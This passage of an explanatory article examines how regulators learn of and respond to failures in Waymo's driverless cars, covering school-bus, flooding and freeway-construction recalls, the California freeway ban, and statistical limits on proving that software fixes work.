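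The regulation also requires manufacturers to record data on the decisions of software-based safety systems and keep it for a year. Such records would have helped explain why the suspended Unitree robot thrashed. A later change that the manufacturer had not planned, including a software change, can require a new assessment if it creates a hazard.

The EU's AI Act adds separate duties for high-risk AI, but the AI Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, delayed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay doesn't affect the Machinery Regulation's start date, so robot makers will have to comply with that law first.

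A United Nations working group approved a draft regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026 and sent it to its parent forum for a vote in June. The draft would require a safety case, an audit of the developer's safety management, physical tests and in-service reporting. Under the January timetable, it would take effect in early 2027. The older UN Regulation 157 covers only automated lane keeping, with a driver ready to take over.

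In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator, NHTSA, acts mainly after release, through investigations and recalls. States can also restrict driverless vehicles through permits. Much of the scrutiny that vehicles get elsewhere through approval before sale therefore comes after failures in service.

### How regulators learn of a failure

A standing federal order requires companies to report crashes that involve automated vehicles. Waymo told NHTSA about the Santa Monica collision the same day and filed the required report five days later. Regulators need another way to learn of hazards that don't cause a crash, such as a car passing a stopped school bus.

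Media reports that a Waymo vehicle had driven around a stopped school bus in Atlanta led NHTSA to open its first investigation into such incidents on 17 October 2025 (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The agency considered similar incidents likely, noting that Waymo was driving two million miles a week.

Most of the known cases of Waymo vehicles illegally passing school buses come from Austin, Texas, where the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Few cities or freeways have similar camera coverage, so a low count elsewhere may mean only that violations weren't recorded.

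Published crash counts can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. Land Line reports that Waymo cars were involved in 536 of the 572 automated-vehicle crashes in California in 2026, up to 19 November. Waymo's count is high mostly because it drives much more than its competitors, and the count doesn't separate crashes that Waymo caused from those in which someone else ran into its cars.

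### Waymo's recalls

Car recalls used to require a trip to the dealer. Waymo owns its robotaxis and can update them remotely, so it has sometimes finished a repair before filing the recall. The table lists four recalls from 2025 and 2026. Another, in November 2026, followed the collision at a junction under police control.

| Problem | Filed | Vehicles | Incidents in the filing | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
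| Stopped school buses | 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations | Software, 5–17 November 2025 |
| Flooded roads | 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | 1 | Limits on where and when cars drive, with a final remedy to follow |
| Freeway construction zones | June 2026 | 3,871 | 13 | Software, 16–29 June 2026, and changes to operations |
| Closed freeway lanes | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 | Still in development in November |

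#### School buses

The school-bus fault came from an interaction between two parts of the software. A long-standing feature made Waymo's cars move if they were blocking a priority vehicle, such as a bus. Waymo told NHTSA in a filing that a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software then treated some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while its lights were still flashing.

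The older feature had not caused this behaviour before. Testing the new prediction method alone might not have revealed the problem, which appeared only when the car combined a new prediction with an old rule. Waymo recorded the first known case on 22 September, found the cause in October and corrected every affected car between 5 and 17 November. It reported no collisions.

The violations continued after Waymo's letter of 5 November. In a memo, the Austin school district counted five, although some of those cars may not yet have received the update. The cars in later cases had received it. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, and a total of 24 since the start of the school year.

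In early December, between the update and those violations, Waymo and the district tested two cars with seven school buses in a car park for four hours (School Transportation News). If each car passed a bus every two minutes, the test would have produced 240 encounters. Even a perfect result would be compatible with a failure rate of 1.2%. The car park also lacked the queues of impatient drivers that can form behind a school bus on the road.

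The immediate cause of the 12 January incident differed from the one in the recall. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent remote staff a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus was picking up children. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

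The update may therefore have worked in that car, which did stop. But a child crossing the road is in the same danger whether the wrong decision comes from software or from a person hundreds of miles away. Fixing one cause is not enough for the safety case, which must show that the cars will stay stopped for school buses.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (an investigation into whether a remedy worked) covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus violations the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. The agency has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate how the rate changed.

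Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. If violations had continued at two a month in term time, there would have been about ten in five months of school, and the chance of seeing none would be roughly one in 22,000. The statement is good evidence of improvement if it is complete and the cars have encountered buses as often as before. It covers only violations that somebody recorded and the police chose to cite.

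#### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists this single event as the origin of a recall of 3,791 vehicles.

Waymo responded the same day by narrowing the cars' operational design domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and tasks for which the system is approved. It changed the maps and used weather information to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. Restricting where the cars drive is quicker than repairing the software and easier to check, because a car kept off a flooded road can't drive into the water. But it works only if the company can predict which roads will flood.

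CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. Waymo's recall filing described the final remedy as still under development, and NHTSA (2026) told the company to submit an amended report once it could describe that remedy.

#### Construction zones and closed lanes

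One Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign into a freeway construction zone on 11 April 2026, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given the cars better information about planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. These cars had prioritised avoiding other hazards too highly, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

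Waymo restricted freeway driving again. From 16 June it installed software meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car when it might be in one. It also gave remote staff more ways to help. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

The problem returned in the autumn. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November, citing the next recall filing. Waymo introduced new restrictions on 6 November to keep its cars away from closed lanes. A few days later, three cars drove into coned-off freeway lanes.

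California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It cited three cars that entered a construction zone on US Route 101 and another that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles slowing traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the DMV dates the Route 101 incident to 5 November. That was before Waymo's new restrictions, so the incident appears to be separate from the three entries that followed them.

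The DMV called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because workers are present in these zones. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, which the ban didn't cover. It filed the closed-lane recall on 19 November.

Waymo says that the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries (The Straits Times), and it described the recalls to Gizmodo as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". It also points to its low overall rate of injury crashes. Both points are relevant, but they don't establish how dangerous it is for a car to enter these closures. The two freeway recalls involve 24 entries in total. Even if the entries were independent, 24 without a collision would be compatible with a 12% chance of a collision per entry. The uncertainty is larger than that because cars that entered the same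 closure on the same day faced similar conditions.

### Why the same failures come back

A large fleet encounters rare situations quickly. Waymo's cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or nearly 4 million a week. At that rate, a situation that occurs once in 10 million miles would come up every two or three weeks, compared with about once in 800 years for a person who drives 12,000 miles a year.

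All the cars also share the same software, so a closure that confuses one Waymo car is likely to confuse the next, whereas a human driver may well notice cones that the previous driver missed. Shared software would explain why five cars made the same mistake in one day in Phoenix and seven in the Bay Area. Austin's police told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of drivers who receive a citation for passing a school bus don't receive a second. The comparison is unfair to Waymo in one respect, because a fleet meets far more buses than any one driver, but it shows that citing one Waymo car changes nothing unless engineers correct the software in all of them.

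Engineers can install a good repair across a fleet with shared software within days, but showing that it works takes much longer. In spring 2026, Waymo had three days with construction-zone incidents in a little over five weeks, or roughly one every two weeks. Nine days passed between the start of the June update and the return to freeways. Even with unchanged software and normal driving, the chance of no incident in that time would have been about even. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all would have taken about six weeks without an incident, and showing a tenfold reduction would have taken more than a year.

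Engineers can shorten this by replaying the recorded incidents in simulation and staging new closures. These tests can show that the cars now handle the situations that led to the recall. They are much weaker evidence of how the cars will handle the next closure, which may have different signs, fewer cones or a police car in an unusual place. The repeated freeway incidents look more like the result of many different rare situations than of a single fault that Waymo failed to remove, although only the company's logs could confirm this.

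Koopman argues in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that the pattern calls into question Waymo's process for validating rapid repairs. He also asks whether a move to end-to-end machine learning has made repairs harder. That is plausible, given the side effects of retraining, but the recall filings don't identify which parts of the software were learned. The school-bus incident involving the remote assistant shows that some failures have other causes.

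After the June recall, Waymo decided for itself when its cars were ready to return to freeways. Under California's ban, the company must first show the DMV that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards (CBS News). The reported conditions don't include a number of tests or a maximum failure rate.

Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, which is a sensible way to gather the missing evidence. A specialist can stop a car from entering a closed lane, and engineers can count the intervention as a failure. To show that the cars would enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without such an intervention, spread across many closures.
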